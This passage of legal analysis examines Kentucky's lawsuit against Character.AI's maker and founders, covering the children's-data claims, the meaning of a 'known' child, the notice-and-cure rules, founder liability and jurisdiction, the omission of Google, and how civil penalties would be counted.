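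The company has a possible defence for training on children's chats. KRS 367.3625 preserves a business's ability to use data for internal research to develop, improve or repair its products, and fine-tuning a chatbot could fit that description. But COPPA has no equally general exception, and a judge would have to decide whether the legislature meant the research clause to weaken the children's rule. That reading would be odd, because the company would need a parent's consent to store a child's chat but not to train on it.

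### What rights does the Act give families?

Some of the Act's protections do not depend on this lawsuit. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Rights of Kentuckians under the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act*, a resident can ask certain businesses to confirm whether they hold the resident's data, provide access to it, correct mistakes in it and delete it. A parent can make these requests for a known child.

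A Kentucky family worried about old chats would probably do better to request their deletion than to wait for a judgment, though a parent might want to get a copy first. Deleting the chats would not undo any training already done on them.

### When is a child "known"?

The Act defines a child but not a "known" child. Until late 2025, Character Technologies relied on the birth dates users typed, so the company can argue that it did not know the age of a 10-year-old who claimed to be 20. Kentucky would need to show that the company had received some other sign that the user was a child.

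| Information the company had | Would it make the child "known"? | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A birth date showing the user was under 13 | Almost certainly | The state says the company tracked users under 13, but no figure is public. |
| The child's statement of her age in a chat | Disputable, if no employee read it | No example involving a child under 13 |
| A message to the help centre giving her age | Probably, at least once somebody read it | Minors complained in 2025, but their exact ages are not public. |
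| An estimate from the company's age model | Disputable, and it may not separate a 12-year-old from a 17-year-old | The company introduced the model in late 2025. |
| Only a false adult birth date | No | The states believe this was common. |

The most promising public allegation is that the company tracked users under 13. If those children had working accounts, the company knew about them, since it had counted them. But it might have been counting people its sign-up page turned away, or accounts it later closed. Kentucky has to show that the company kept chats from these children after the Act took effect.

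Judging by the public accounts, the restored passages do not settle this. Bot Mutiny gives no separate number for under-13s among the 2.1 million accounts registered to minors. Horwitz mentions children in the quoted chats, but they could be as old as 17, too old to count as children under the Act. The number of under-13 accounts is therefore the most important missing figure for Count III, and the company should be able to supply it quickly.

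The states' other argument about age may hurt this count. They told the bankruptcy court that "significant under-18 user data was misclassified as adult data" because the company had no adequate age checks. Data that the company wrongly classified as adult is hard to describe as data from a known child, though the misclassification is a good criticism of the product. On a strict reading, a company has fewer duties under the Act if it asks fewer questions about age.

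Some states address this problem by statute. California's privacy law, for example, treats a business that willfully disregards a consumer's age as if it knew the consumer's age. Kentucky's Act has no such provision, but Coleman could still ask Judge Shepherd to read "known" broadly, arguing that a company should not benefit from ignoring obvious signs of a user's age. The company would reply that the legislature could have copied California's wording and did not.

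What children say in chats could give the state a better argument. Federal Trade Commission guidance on COPPA explains that a service can gain actual knowledge of a user's age by asking "age identifying" questions, such as what grade the user is in. The guidance is aimed at ordinary websites, but a friendly character might ask that question in its second or third message. If a child answers "fifth grade", the state could argue that the company's own product asked for her age and received it.

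The company would answer that a model predicting the next word does not learn a fact as an employee would, and that nobody can read billions of messages. These arguments have some merit, but the company already runs classifiers over its chats to find harmful content, and its newer age model draws on users' behaviour. Once it has software that looks for signs of youth, it will find it harder to claim that it missed a user's plain statement of age. Better age checks could therefore protect children but also increase the company's legal exposure, so the privacy law could discourage the company from adopting them.

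### Did Kentucky sue too early?

Only the attorney general can enforce the Consumer Data Protection Act, so a parent cannot sue under it. The enforcement section, KRS 367.3627, also gives companies a chance to fix their mistakes:

1. Before bringing an action, the attorney general must give the company 30 days' written notice of the provisions he believes it has violated or is violating.
2. If the company fixes the problem within that time and promises in writing not to repeat it, he cannot sue for damages.
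3. If the company continues the violation or breaks its promise, he can seek up to $7,500 for each continued violation.

The January complaint does not mention a notice. Coleman may have sent one privately, but he could not have completed the 30-day notice period before filing. The Act took effect on New Year's Day and Kentucky sued a week later, so even a notice sent that day would have had more than three weeks left to run. An earlier notice might not have helped, because nobody could violate the Act before it was in force.

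The wording of Count III adds to the difficulty. The state alleges that the company's conduct "will violate the KCDPA upon its effective date" (the state's abbreviation for the Act) and asks for a declaration about what would happen "if continued". This wording would have suited a complaint filed in December 2025, but the law had been in force for a week when the state sued, and the count did not allege that the company had broken it on any particular day.

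The lawyers were not consistent about this. In the motion to seal filed with the complaint, they described the company's ongoing processing as "violative of the Consumer Data Protection Act". Swift (2026), in *Kentucky suit against Character.AI is first state-level case over chatbots in US*, likewise reported that the state alleged the company had "violated" the Act. The count itself is worded more cautiously, perhaps because the lawyers drafted it before the new year and did not update it.

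Kentucky's lawyers may also have chosen the future tense deliberately. Count III asks only for a declaration and an injunction, not the damages that would follow if the company failed to cure a violation. Kentucky could argue that it is asking the court to settle what the law requires of an ongoing practice, and is not yet seeking to punish a violation. Kentucky courts can declare the parties' rights when there is an actual controversy between them, and a dispute over millions of stored chats qualifies.

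Character Technologies has a good argument that the attorney general must give 30 days' notice before bringing any action for a violation, even though a successful cure blocks only damages. If the attorney general could skip the notice by asking for a declaration, companies would lose much of the protection the legislature gave them. An injunction against violating the Act also looks a lot like enforcement, whatever the count is called.

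The company probably has the stronger argument here, but winning might not help it much. A judge who found the count premature would most likely dismiss it but let the state refile it. Coleman could then send a notice, wait 30 days and plead an actual violation. He has had time to do that many times since January, so failing to fix the count would become harder to excuse as the case went on.

The state should also connect Count III to its closing list of requests. The state requests there a declaration that the defendants violated the Consumer Protection Act and the common law, along with injunctions and penalties tied to the Consumer Protection Act. The list doesn't mention the Consumer Data Protection Act, which is odd because Count III seeks only a declaration. A general request for "any other relief" probably covers the gap.

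### Is there still anything for Count III to stop?

Five weeks before the Act took effect, Character Technologies stopped offering open-ended chat to users it identified as minors, so a user it knew was 11 could no longer confide in an "older sister" chatbot every night. The company could therefore argue that the practice described in Count III had largely ended.

The company's old chats are the main reason this answer may fail. Processing includes storage, so keeping a known child's 2024 conversations on a server in 2026 would still be processing. Minors could still reread their chats after the change, so the company had not deleted them all. Kentucky can argue that the company needed a parent's consent to keep and use the chats, even if it collected them before the law existed. The company would say that this applies the law retroactively. The state's reading seems more natural if the company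 actively uses the chats than if it only archives them.

Training is a harder question. A company that fine-tuned its model on children's chats in 2024 could still be running that model in 2026 without opening the original chats. The state would have to show either that the company used the stored conversations again or that the model itself contains personal data. Models sometimes repeat passages from their training text, but that would not prove that this model retains any particular child's message.

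Stories and image generation also remained open to minors. The rule for known children applies to any personal data, even though a child may reveal less while arranging a scene between two characters than in an intimate conversation. If the company let a user it knew was 12 use Stories without a parent's consent, that could be a current violation.

A cure would have to deal with all of this. For accounts with declared ages under 13, the company could delete the data or ask parents for consent. It could also retrain its models without the chats from those accounts, though this would be expensive. The Act does not specify whether stopping further training would be enough, so the company and Coleman could easily disagree over whether the violations had been cured.

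Another part of the Act, KRS 367.3621, may help the state find out what happened. It requires businesses to assess the risks of sensitive data processing that begins on or after 1 June 2026, and the attorney general can demand to see the assessment during an investigation. If the company wrote one for children's chats, the assessment would probably explain the alleged data flow far better than the complaint does.

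### How does Count II reach older chats?

The Consumer Data Protection Act took effect in 2026, so it does not apply to most of the alleged collection, which happened earlier. Count II avoids this problem by relying on the Consumer Protection Act, which was in force when Character.AI opened to the public in 2022. The state calls the collection and use of children's data "unfair", which under that Act means unconscionable.

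| | Count II | Count III |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct before 2026 | Covered | Not covered, except for data the company still processes |
| Users aged 13 to 17 | Can be covered | Mainly covered through other types of sensitive data |
| Knowledge of a child's exact age | Not strictly required | Required for the children's rule |
| 30-day notice and cure | Not required | Required before an action |
| Main difficulty | Showing that the practice was unconscionable | Showing that the child was known and the suit was not premature |

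Count II also involves a different kind of knowledge. Kentucky alleges that the company designed Character.AI "knowing that it would attract, engage, and retain underage users", including children under 13. This allegation doesn't rely on the age of one particular user, so evidence about the audience as a whole could support it. For example, a marketing plan aimed at middle schools would be very strong evidence, even if every child had entered a false birth date.

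The state can cite COPPA as long-standing public policy to explain why the practice was unfair. It can then use COPPA's rule for services directed to children, which applies even if the company doesn't know a user's age. But Character.AI as a whole looks more like a general-audience service. It has cartoon dogs, but also romances and historical figures, and surveys suggest that it is far from the most popular chatbot among children. Kentucky might have a stronger argument that parts of the service were directed to children, if the company itself promoted characters like the cartoon dogs.

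The state must also explain what the children lost. It alleges a "substantial injury to Kentucky consumers that is not outweighed by countervailing benefits" but does not describe that injury in any detail. The 11-year-old in the example paid nothing and might never notice that the model had learned from her message. Kentucky could say that she lost control over an intimate conversation and her parents lost the chance to refuse. These are real losses, but a judge used to applying "unconscionable" to oppressive contracts may want something more concrete.

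Real chats can also help a company train filters to detect when someone is in danger, including in subtle cases that a list of phrases would miss. That could justify keeping some children's conversations under tight controls, but it would be a poor reason to use them to make the characters more engrossing. The purpose of the training therefore matters a great deal. The state alleges that it was to improve the model and earn subscriptions, and the company's engineers could presumably say whether safety was part of it.

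Character Technologies may object that Count II is just Count III without the cure period. The legislature wrote detailed rules for personal data, gave companies 30 days to fix violations, and might not have expected the attorney general to enforce the same standards through a vaguer law. This objection is fairly strong for conduct in 2026 but much weaker for earlier years, when the Consumer Data Protection Act and its cure period were not yet in effect. COPPA had also set rules for handling the data of children under 13 long before Character.AI existed.

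Count II is probably the more useful count for Kentucky. It is vaguer, but it covers the years when the company collected most of the chats, and it does not depend on the timing of a notice.

This claim could be stronger if the company concealed how it used children's data. In Count I, the state alleges that the company did not disclose that it used this data to improve the model and generate revenue. A parent might accept that a character needs to remember yesterday's conversation but object to the company using it to build a product for strangers. If the company hid that second use, the practice looks more like taking advantage of people who could not object than like ordinary software development.

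The conditions the states want to place on a buyer in the proposed bankruptcy sale of the stored chats give some idea of what they would consider fair. The conditions would allow training on the chats with proper consent, but not "beyond the uses to which consumers and parents validly consented." They would also let every user delete their data before a sale.

### Do the laws in Count IV fit a chatbot?

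In Count IV, Kentucky accuses the defendants of storing children's chats and health-related statements without parental consent or "sufficient security controls", but most of the laws it cites deal with other subjects.

KRS 365.732, Kentucky's data breach law, requires a business to notify residents when an unauthorised person obtains certain unencrypted information about them, such as a name together with a Social Security number. It does not require parental consent to store a chat. The law does not fit the facts alleged in Count IV, which mentions the statute only in its heading and does not describe a breach. It might have been relevant if hackers had taken children's payment details.

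KRS 365.734 is a little closer, because it restricts what cloud computing companies can do with students' data. But it covers services designed and marketed for K-12 schools, such as a homework platform that a school district buys. Kentucky doesn't allege that Character Technologies sold Character.AI to schools, and opening an entertainment app at home doesn't by itself make a child a "student" under this law.

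Even if the statute applied, it might not prohibit the training. It allows a provider to process student data to provide, improve or develop its service, and fine-tuning could count as improvement. Other purposes require a parent's express permission. The statute does ban selling student data or using it for advertising, but Count IV is about collection, storage and security.

The constitutional provisions have a more basic problem, because they mainly limit what the government can do and Character Technologies is a private company. Section 1 of the Kentucky Constitution lists inherent rights such as life, liberty and the pursuit of safety and happiness. Section 10 protects people and their papers from unreasonable searches and seizures. If the police read a teenager's chats without a warrant, the teenager would have an obvious argument under Section 10. The state does not explain how a private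 company could violate either section.

In *Kentucky New Era v. City of Hopkinsville* (2013), a newspaper asked for police records under Kentucky's Open Records Act, and the city removed private citizens' details, including home addresses, phone numbers and Social Security numbers. The Kentucky Supreme Court upheld the redactions. The case supports the general point that people keep a privacy interest in information they have given to somebody else. But the court was deciding what a city must show to a newspaper, so the case does not settle what a business must do before it stores a customer's messages.

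Kentucky's common law lets a person sue a private party for some invasions of privacy, such as intruding on their private affairs. Count IV does not bring that claim, which the child, rather than the state, would normally have to bring. The count also does not cite a provision that authorises the civil penalties it requests.

Judge Shepherd could therefore dismiss Count IV without rejecting the idea that children's chats deserve protection. The count's weaknesses could still slightly affect the other counts, because Kentucky cites the same statutes as evidence of the public policy that the company allegedly offended. The Consumer Data Protection Act would suit the security complaint better, since it requires businesses to protect personal data with reasonable safeguards, but Count III, as Kentucky wrote it in January, does not mention that duty.

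## Why are the founders being sued, and why not Google?

Kentucky brings all five counts against Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas personally, as well as against Character Technologies. The state alleges that the two founders learned at Google how a human-like chatbot could harm people and then released one anyway. It has a reasonable argument that Shazeer is responsible for some of what the company did before he left in August 2024, and a weaker one about De Freitas. But both men live in California, and a Kentucky court may not have jurisdiction over them.

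The founders became more important when the company went bankrupt, as Dupré reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). They may be able to pay a judgment that the company can't, unless the bankruptcy shields them too.

### What did they build at Google?

The Kentucky Attorney General says that De Freitas invented Meena, an early Google chatbot, with Shazeer's help, and that Google refused to release it because of safety concerns. Both men then worked on LaMDA, a larger model for open-ended conversation.

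*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a system that already resembled Character.AI. The researchers gave the model one opening line introducing itself as Mount Everest, and raters judged that 91% of its messages fitted the role. Character.AI's definitions also use text to give a model its role.

To make LaMDA safer, the researchers collected 8,000 conversations and paid people to mark the unsafe replies. They trained the model to predict those ratings, so it could draft several replies, discard any that scored badly and send the best of the rest. This helped much more than making the model bigger, but LaMDA still did far worse on safety than the people the researchers asked to write replies.

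Kentucky relies mainly on the problems that Thoppilan and colleagues left unsolved:

- Their testers found common failures but tended to miss rare ones, which could be severe.
- Their safety score ignored slow harms, such as a user coming to depend on the chatbot.
- People tend to treat a human-like system as a person even when they know it isn't one.

The last problem is awkward for a company that relied on a notice in every chat saying that the character was not real.

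The state argues that the founders endorsed these safety goals in February 2022 and launched Character.AI seven months later without finishing the work. The paper is good evidence that both men knew about the general risks, since they are two of its 60 authors. It is weaker evidence that Character.AI wasn't ready. The researchers called their model a recipe for eventually making "production-ready versions", which helps Kentucky, but they presented much of the remaining work as long-term research rather than as requirements for a launch. They were also describing Google's model, so Kentucky still has to show what Character Technologies did, or failed to do, about the same risks in its own.

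### Why did they leave?

Megan Garcia's lawsuit gives a clearer history than Kentucky's. The *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises her allegation that the founders asked Google to release LaMDA in 2021. In her account, Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to stay. They began working on their startup while still at Google and left in November 2021. The judge assumed Garcia's allegations were true, as judges do at that stage, so this is not a finding of fact.

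Kentucky instead puts Google's decision after the June 2022 controversy over Google engineer Blake Lemoine's public claim that LaMDA was sentient. Garcia's dates fit better with the LaMDA paper, which notes beside both founders' names that they did the work "while at Google". Those dates would also help Kentucky more, because they would mean the founders heard Google's objections before they left.

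In the April 2023 interview, Shazeer attributed Google's reluctance to weighing risk against possible gain. He said a startup could move faster, and that the plan was to build the product and "launch as fast as we can". A jury could take this as an admission that he put speed ahead of safety, but it could also be an ordinary business remark, since Google had a valuable reputation to protect and a new company didn't. Shazeer did not say in the quoted remarks that he had skipped any particular safety test.

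Kentucky goes further elsewhere and claims he publicly acknowledged that Google considered the technology "too dangerous to release". The state puts those words in quotation marks but gives no source, and they do not appear in the interview remarks it quotes. If he did say this, Kentucky should produce the recording, because it would be much better evidence than the remark about speed.

### What was the 2024 deal?

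Character Technologies announced its agreement with Google on 2 August 2024. Garcia alleged that the deal was worth $2.7 billion and gave Google a non-exclusive licence to the company's language model, leaving Character Technologies free to keep using the model and license it to others. Google rehired both founders and took on several other important employees. It also gave up a convertible note, a loan that it could have turned into shares.

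Garcia alleged that the founders left behind "a shell of a company". Kentucky does not argue this, and mentions the licence only as a possible source of future revenue. The deal may still matter if the state tries to recover money from the founders. Kentucky describes Shazeer as a majority shareholder, so he would have received a large share of anything the company paid its owners.

### When does a founder have to pay?

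A corporation is legally separate from the people who own and run it, so they don't normally have to pay its debts. But they remain responsible for their own conduct. If a shop manager writes a false advertisement, he can be liable for it even though he wrote it for the shop. In *Smith v. Isaacs* (1989), the Kentucky Supreme Court applied this rule to people who commit torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) on a corporation's behalf. The Consumer Protection Act defines "person" to include both human beings and companies.

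Kentucky alleges that each founder "formulated, directed, controlled, had the authority to control, or participated in" the unlawful practices. The Federal Trade Commission uses the same wording when it sues executives. In those cases, federal courts hold an executive liable if he took part in the deception or had authority to control it, but they order him to pay only if he also knew about it or recklessly ignored it. Judge Shepherd doesn't have to adopt that test. He might well hesitate to penalise a founder just for having authority, since the Kentucky penalty requires a willful violation.

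A court can also "pierce the corporate veil", which means disregarding the company's separate existence and making its owners pay for what it did, even if they played no part in it. Under *Inter-Tel Technologies v. Linn Station Properties* (2012), a Kentucky court can do this only if it finds that the owner dominated the company so completely that the two were no longer really separate, and that treating them as separate would reward fraud or promote injustice. Typical evidence would be that the owner paid his mortgage from the company's account or gave the company almost no money to operate with.

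Kentucky pleads both theories, but nearly all the detail it gives is about the founders' own conduct. For the other theory, it alleges that each defendant was the "alter ego" of the others and that they formed a single enterprise, but it gives no examples of mixed bank accounts or ignored corporate formalities. Garcia alleged that the company raised $193 million from investors in 2023, so it would be hard to portray the company as an empty shell at that point.

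| | Shazeer | De Freitas |
|---|---|---|
| Former position | Chief executive | President |
| Alleged shareholding | Majority | Size not stated |
| Alleged technical role | Designed and coded much of the model | The same |
| Alleged control | Safety, user interface and data collection | Staff and contractors who developed the product |
| Quoted public statements | Interviews in January and April 2023 | None |

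The deception claim fits Shazeer better. He personally told the public that Character.AI would help lonely and depressed people, and he was chief executive when the company's website said the product "should never produce" harmful replies. If he approved that page, he took part in making that statement. Garcia also alleged that, before August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. Kentucky doesn't use this allegation in its January complaint, but parents are much more likely to see an age rating than to hear a technology podcast.

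De Freitas made none of the statements on Kentucky's list. Writing code for a model isn't making a false statement about it, so the state would have to show that he approved the company's assurances or helped conceal its risks. Kentucky's unfairness claim applies to him more readily because it concerns the product's design.

### What about conduct after August 2024?

Most of Kentucky's best evidence about what the company knew dates from after the founders left. Garcia sued more than two months later, and the help-centre complaints, restored chats and Karandeep Anand's safety statements all date from 2025. Kentucky alleges that the founders directed the company "at all times relevant", but doesn't explain how they could have done so once they worked for Google.

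The state could reply that an engineer who designs a dangerous machine is still responsible for it after changing jobs. That is a fair argument if the 2025 chats came from a model or design choice that the founders made before they left. But the company developed a separate model for teenagers in late 2024, and when it announced the Google deal, it said it would use other companies' models more. Kentucky would have to identify which model produced each reply and what the founders had contributed to it.

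Sewell Setzer's and Juliana Peralta's conversations are better evidence against the founders, because both children died while Shazeer and De Freitas ran the company. To win a penalty, the state would also need evidence of what the two men knew at the time, such as an email about sexual chats with minors or a decision to postpone work on a filter.

The data claim in Count III is particularly hard to bring against the founders because it concerns processing under a law that took effect in January 2026, about 17 months after the deal. An injunction against them would also achieve little, since they no longer run the product.

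Florida has similarly sued both OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Dickerson reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026) that a federal judge had returned the case to a Florida court. Altman still ran OpenAI, so Florida doesn't have the same problem with dates.

### Can a Kentucky court judge two Californians?

A court needs personal jurisdiction, which means legal power over each defendant. Kentucky can establish this fairly easily for Character Technologies because the company does business there. But the company's ties to Kentucky don't automatically count as the founders' own.

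Kentucky's statute on out-of-state defendants is no longer much of an obstacle. The Kentucky Legislature's *Personal jurisdiction of courts over nonresident* (KRS 454.210) lets a court exercise jurisdiction on any basis that the state and federal constitutions allow. It lists examples, such as doing business in Kentucky or supplying goods there. Before a 2024 amendment, the claim had to arise from one of the listed activities.

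The federal due process clause is harder to satisfy. Since neither founder lives in Kentucky, the state has to show that each founder deliberately directed his activities there, that its claims relate to those activities, and that making him defend himself in Kentucky would be fair. Showing that he could have predicted Kentuckians would use the app is not enough.

*Calder v. Jones* (1984) is a useful comparison. An actress in California sued a reporter and an editor in Florida over a story in the *National Enquirer*. The two men compared themselves to a welder who works on a boiler that later explodes in another state, where he has no control over his employer's sales. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the comparison because they had aimed the story at California, where the actress lived and worked. The Court also said that courts must assess each employee's own contacts with the state.

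Shazeer and De Freitas fall somewhere between the reporter and the welder. Unlike the welder, they allegedly profited from the product's sales and controlled where the company offered it. But they designed it for the whole country, and Kentucky doesn't describe a trip, meeting or advertisement that either man directed at the state. Kentucky argues that they aimed their conduct at "a nationwide market that includes Kentucky", which would be true of almost any founder of an American app company.

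That argument is weak after *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011). A British manufacturer had sought customers throughout the United States, but the Supreme Court held that New Jersey courts lacked jurisdiction over it in a case about a machine that injured a worker there. No opinion won a majority, and very few of the machines had reached New Jersey. Character.AI has far more customers in Kentucky, but that mainly strengthens the case for jurisdiction over the company.

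The Kentucky Supreme Court recently considered a similar problem in a lawsuit against Bearman, an out-of-state handgun maker. According to Mealey's *Kentucky High Court* (2025), the court found enough evidence to satisfy the state's statute but not enough to decide the due process question, because Bearman had handed over information late. *Kentucky Supreme Court Expands Jurisdictional Reach Over Out of State Manufacturers*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, gives Kentucky-specific distribution agreements and advertising aimed at the state as examples of evidence that could show a manufacturer had deliberately entered the market.

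Kentucky could look for similar evidence about the founders. For example, it could find out who approved the company's registration there in August 2023, or whether Shazeer reviewed plans to win users in particular states. Without such evidence, I think the founders have the better argument.

The case for jurisdiction over De Freitas also contains what looks like a copying mistake. After describing his work on Meena, the state says the injuries arose from "Shazeer's personal decisions and directives", the same phrase it used about Shazeer two paragraphs earlier. The state describes De Freitas's own work elsewhere, so the mistake may not defeat jurisdiction. But a court has to assess each founder separately, and it can't use Shazeer's decisions to establish jurisdiction over De Freitas.

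### How did the Florida court handle this?

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida didn't settle whether it had jurisdiction over the founders. Garcia conceded that neither Florida's statute nor the due process clause gave the court direct power over them. She argued that they were the company's alter egos, so its contacts with Florida should count as theirs.

Garcia never used the phrase "alter ego" in her amended complaint, but the judge thought some of her allegations could conceivably support the theory. She had alleged that the founders personally coded much of the model, directed employees, created the company to get around Google's safety rules and then returned to Google. In May 2025, the judge denied the founders' request for dismissal but let them renew it after 90 days, to give Garcia time to gather evidence about jurisdiction.

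The order kept the founders in the case while the parties investigated whether the court had jurisdiction over them. Tech Justice Law, a legal group that represented the family, overstated the order when it described the founders as "subject to the Court's jurisdiction due to their personal involvement". Garcia settled in January 2026.

Kentucky almost exactly copied Garcia's wording about coding the model and directing employees, but its main argument for jurisdiction is the direct one that Garcia gave up. Although Kentucky's statute may be broader than Florida's, the same due process clause applies in both states. If the direct argument fails, Kentucky would have to rely on its brief alter ego allegation, which has less factual support than Garcia's.

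The founders raised the same objection in Texas. Shazeer argued that the families had shown no connection between him, the state and their claims, according to MLex's *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas* (2025). MLex's *Character.AI co-founders can be sued in Texas for harming children, parents argue* (2025) reports the parents' reply that the founders had "dominated and controlled" the company by, among other things, financing and designing the product. Founders often finance and design their companies' first products, so if a court treated that alone as enough, many of them could face lawsuits in every state.

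### Why isn't Google a defendant?

Kentucky doesn't accuse Google of breaking the law. It describes Google as the more cautious company, which kept its chatbots from the public. A Google spokesman told Horwitz that the company had played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

The Florida and Texas families did sue Google. A Texas mother who is also suing the company and its founders told senators that Google had "knowingly aided in the development" of Character.AI, according to testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). In the Florida case, Garcia also sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, but later agreed to drop Alphabet from the suit.

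Google told the Florida court that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI and was only an investor and service provider. The judge let Garcia pursue two claims against it:

- **Supplying a component.** A company can be liable for providing a defective part, or for helping to build a part into a product that becomes defective as a result. The judge said that using technology similar to LaMDA would not be enough, because Google had made that technology public. But Garcia alleged that Google had also contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI itself.
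- **Aiding and abetting.** Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew about the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. She cited Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers and the specialised computing services it provided from May 2023. The judge distinguished those services from a social media account that anybody can open.

These rulings assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, and Google settled before she had to prove them. Google's denial could be literally accurate even if it supplied the computing power, because helping to run a product is different from developing it, and Character.AI had been open to the public for eight months by May 2023.

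Kentucky doesn't explain why it left Google out, but its claims fit Google less well than Garcia's do. The state has no product liability count, and none of the allegedly misleading statements came from Google. The licence let Google use a language model but didn't give it control of the app, so ordering Google to change how Character.AI treats children would probably achieve little.

Unjust enrichment might be the easiest of Kentucky's existing claims to extend to Google. The state alleges that Character Technologies used children's conversations to improve its model, and Google later licensed the company's model. Kentucky would have to show that the version Google received was trained on those conversations, and that it would be unfair for Google to keep the benefit even though it paid for the model.

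## What could the court order, and how large could the penalties be?

Kentucky ends its complaint with a prayer for relief, the list of orders it wants from the court. The Kentucky Attorney General does not give a total dollar amount. The civil penalties might be $24,000 or more than $20 million for the same conduct, depending on what the court counts as one violation.

### What does Kentucky ask for?

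| Request | What it would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A declaration of willful violations and unjust enrichment | Put an official finding on record | Pays nobody by itself |
| Permanent injunctions | Forbid unlawful practices, including by successors and assigns | The wording is very general |
| Civil penalties "of $2,000" for each willful violation | Punish the defendants and deter others | $2,000 is the maximum, so the court can order less |
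| Disgorgement of "all" ill-gotten gains | Take away the profit | The state must show which gains came from unlawful conduct |
| Costs and attorneys' fees | Repay the state for bringing the case | Fees usually need a statute that allows them |
| Prejudgment interest | Make up for delay in payment | Suits a fixed debt better than a penalty the court has yet to set |
| A jury trial | Let jurors decide disputed facts | A judge would still decide on an injunction |

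Kentucky also makes two general requests for any other proper relief.

The declaration could help Kentuckians who paid for the app. Under KRS 367.220, a judgment for the attorney general counts as initial proof of an unlawful practice in a buyer's own lawsuit. Buyers can sue up to a year after the attorney general's case ends, but they would still have to show that they lost money or property.

WNKY's *AG Coleman sues AI chatbot company in relation to child safety* reported that the state wants "monetary damages" from the company, but the prayer does not include damages. It also omits restitution, which the state asks for in Counts I and II. That omission may be an oversight, and the general requests probably leave room for restitution. KRS 367.200 lets a court return money that people paid because of an unlawful practice. That would be about $120 for each year a Character.AI subscriber paid,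 and nothing for free users.

The request for attorneys' fees may depend on one of the weaker counts. In Kentucky, each side pays its own lawyers unless a statute or contract provides otherwise. The Consumer Data Protection Act lets the attorney general recover legal fees and the cost of his investigation, as FindLaw's *Kentucky Revised Statutes Title XXIX. Commerce and Trade § 367.3627* (2025) shows. The penalty section of the Consumer Protection Act has no such clause. If Judge Shepherd dismisses Count III, the data protection claim, as premature, the state could win the rest of the case and still have to pay its own lawyers.

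### What counts as one violation?

Suppose the court finds that Character Technologies willfully published 12 misleading statements. At $2,000 per violation, the maximum penalty would be $24,000. If the court instead counts one violation for each of 10,000 underage accounts in Kentucky, the maximum would be $20 million. The larger figure is plausible because Kentucky's proportional share of the accounts registered to minors is about 28,000, which would bring the maximum to $56 million.

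The main Kentucky ruling on how to count violations is the 2019 decision about National, the career college with the misleading employment rate. The trial judge treated each day the figure stayed online as a separate violation and set the penalty at $20 a day, which came to $22,960 for 1,148 days. The attorney general had wanted $2,000 a day, or almost $2.3 million.

Maze threw out the daily penalty because the Act did not mention days. A neighbouring provision did, so the legislature knew how to write a daily penalty. Maze also reasoned that rerunning a newspaper advertisement takes a new decision each time, while leaving a web page up may not.

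Maze also rejected National's argument that there was only one violation, and counted the original publication plus every later edit that added or changed substantive material related to the misleading figure. The attorney general had alleged hundreds of changes in that part of the website, so the trial judge had to decide which ones were relevant. Fewer violations did not guarantee a smaller penalty, because the judge could impose up to $2,000 for each, and 12 violations at that maximum would have exceeded the original penalty.

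Under this rule, the promise in Character.AI's Safety Center would be one violation, plus one for each related edit, however many Kentucky parents read it. Kentucky has a better argument for a high count with the chats, because a chatbot writes a new reply to every message, while National's page went unchanged for long periods.

However, Maze required a "separate, affirmative act" or decision by the defendant for each violation. Character Technologies can argue that no employee chose to send a particular reply, and that its only decision was to release the model. That rule would be lenient toward any company that automates its conduct. A judge might compromise, for example by counting each child who received a harmful reply, or each decision to keep the product open to minors after a serious warning.

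Besides listing accounts, Kentucky would have to show that the unlawful conduct reached those users and that the company was at least inexcusably careless about it.

### What changed in April 2026?

Three months after Kentucky sued, the state legislature rewrote the counting rule. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to operations in the Office of the Attorney General* (2026) had already included the new wording and described deterrence as a primary purpose of the Consumer Protection Act. Legislators passed the wording in the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 869* (2026), a fiscal bill that also covers jet fuel and tax credits, and the governor signed it on 27 April.

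The maximum is still $2,000 per violation, but the Kentucky Revised Statutes now treat an unlawful practice as a separate violation for each:

- consumer it was aimed at or applied to, even if that person lost no money;
- transaction that involved it, including each advertisement or communication;
- separately identifiable practice, even within the same transaction.

If a continuing practice is not tied to a particular person or transaction, each day is a violation. That is the method Maze rejected.

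Penalties could be very large if each communication counts as a separate violation. If a chatbot sent one teenager 500 unlawful messages, the maximum for that teenager alone would be $1 million. A court does not have to order the maximum, and it may consider the company's good or bad faith, the severity of the harm, how long the conduct lasted, the profit from it, any earlier violations and the company's ability to pay.

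The new penalty rule probably does not apply to most of the conduct in this case. Under KRS 446.080, a Kentucky statute is not retroactive unless the legislature expressly makes it so. In House Bill 869, the Kentucky General Assembly expressly made a provision about reimbursing fire districts retroactive and applied it to pending lawsuits, but it did not do the same for the penalty rule.

Coleman could argue that the amendment only clarifies what "violation" always meant. That argument would be hard to reconcile with Maze, at least for daily counting. The amended section also describes the penalties as "intended to punish and deter", and judges tend to be reluctant to increase punishments retroactively.

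The new rule is more useful to Kentucky for anything unlawful the company did after 27 April. By then, Character Technologies had withdrawn open-ended chat from users it identified as minors, so the harshest method of counting violations applies to a period that was probably the least harmful. The state would have to rely on conduct such as misleading safety claims that remained online, harmful scenes in Stories, or continued use of children's data. One practice that continued from 27 April until the day before the bankruptcy filing would count as 168 violations.

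The company might also challenge the amendment's validity. Section 51 of the Kentucky Constitution limits a law to one subject, which the title must express, and consumer penalties are an odd fit for "an Act relating to fiscal matters". Courts usually read that requirement generously, so the challenge seems unlikely to succeed.

The table applies two rates to the possible counts: the $2,000 maximum and the $20 that the trial judge chose in National's case.

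| What the court counts | Violations | At $2,000 each | At $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 misleading statements | 12 | $24,000 | $240 |
| One continuing practice, 27 April to 11 October 2026 | 168 | $336,000 | $3,360 |
| 10,000 underage accounts | 10,000 | $20 million | $200,000 |
| The same accounts, with two separate practices each | 20,000 | $40 million | $400,000 |
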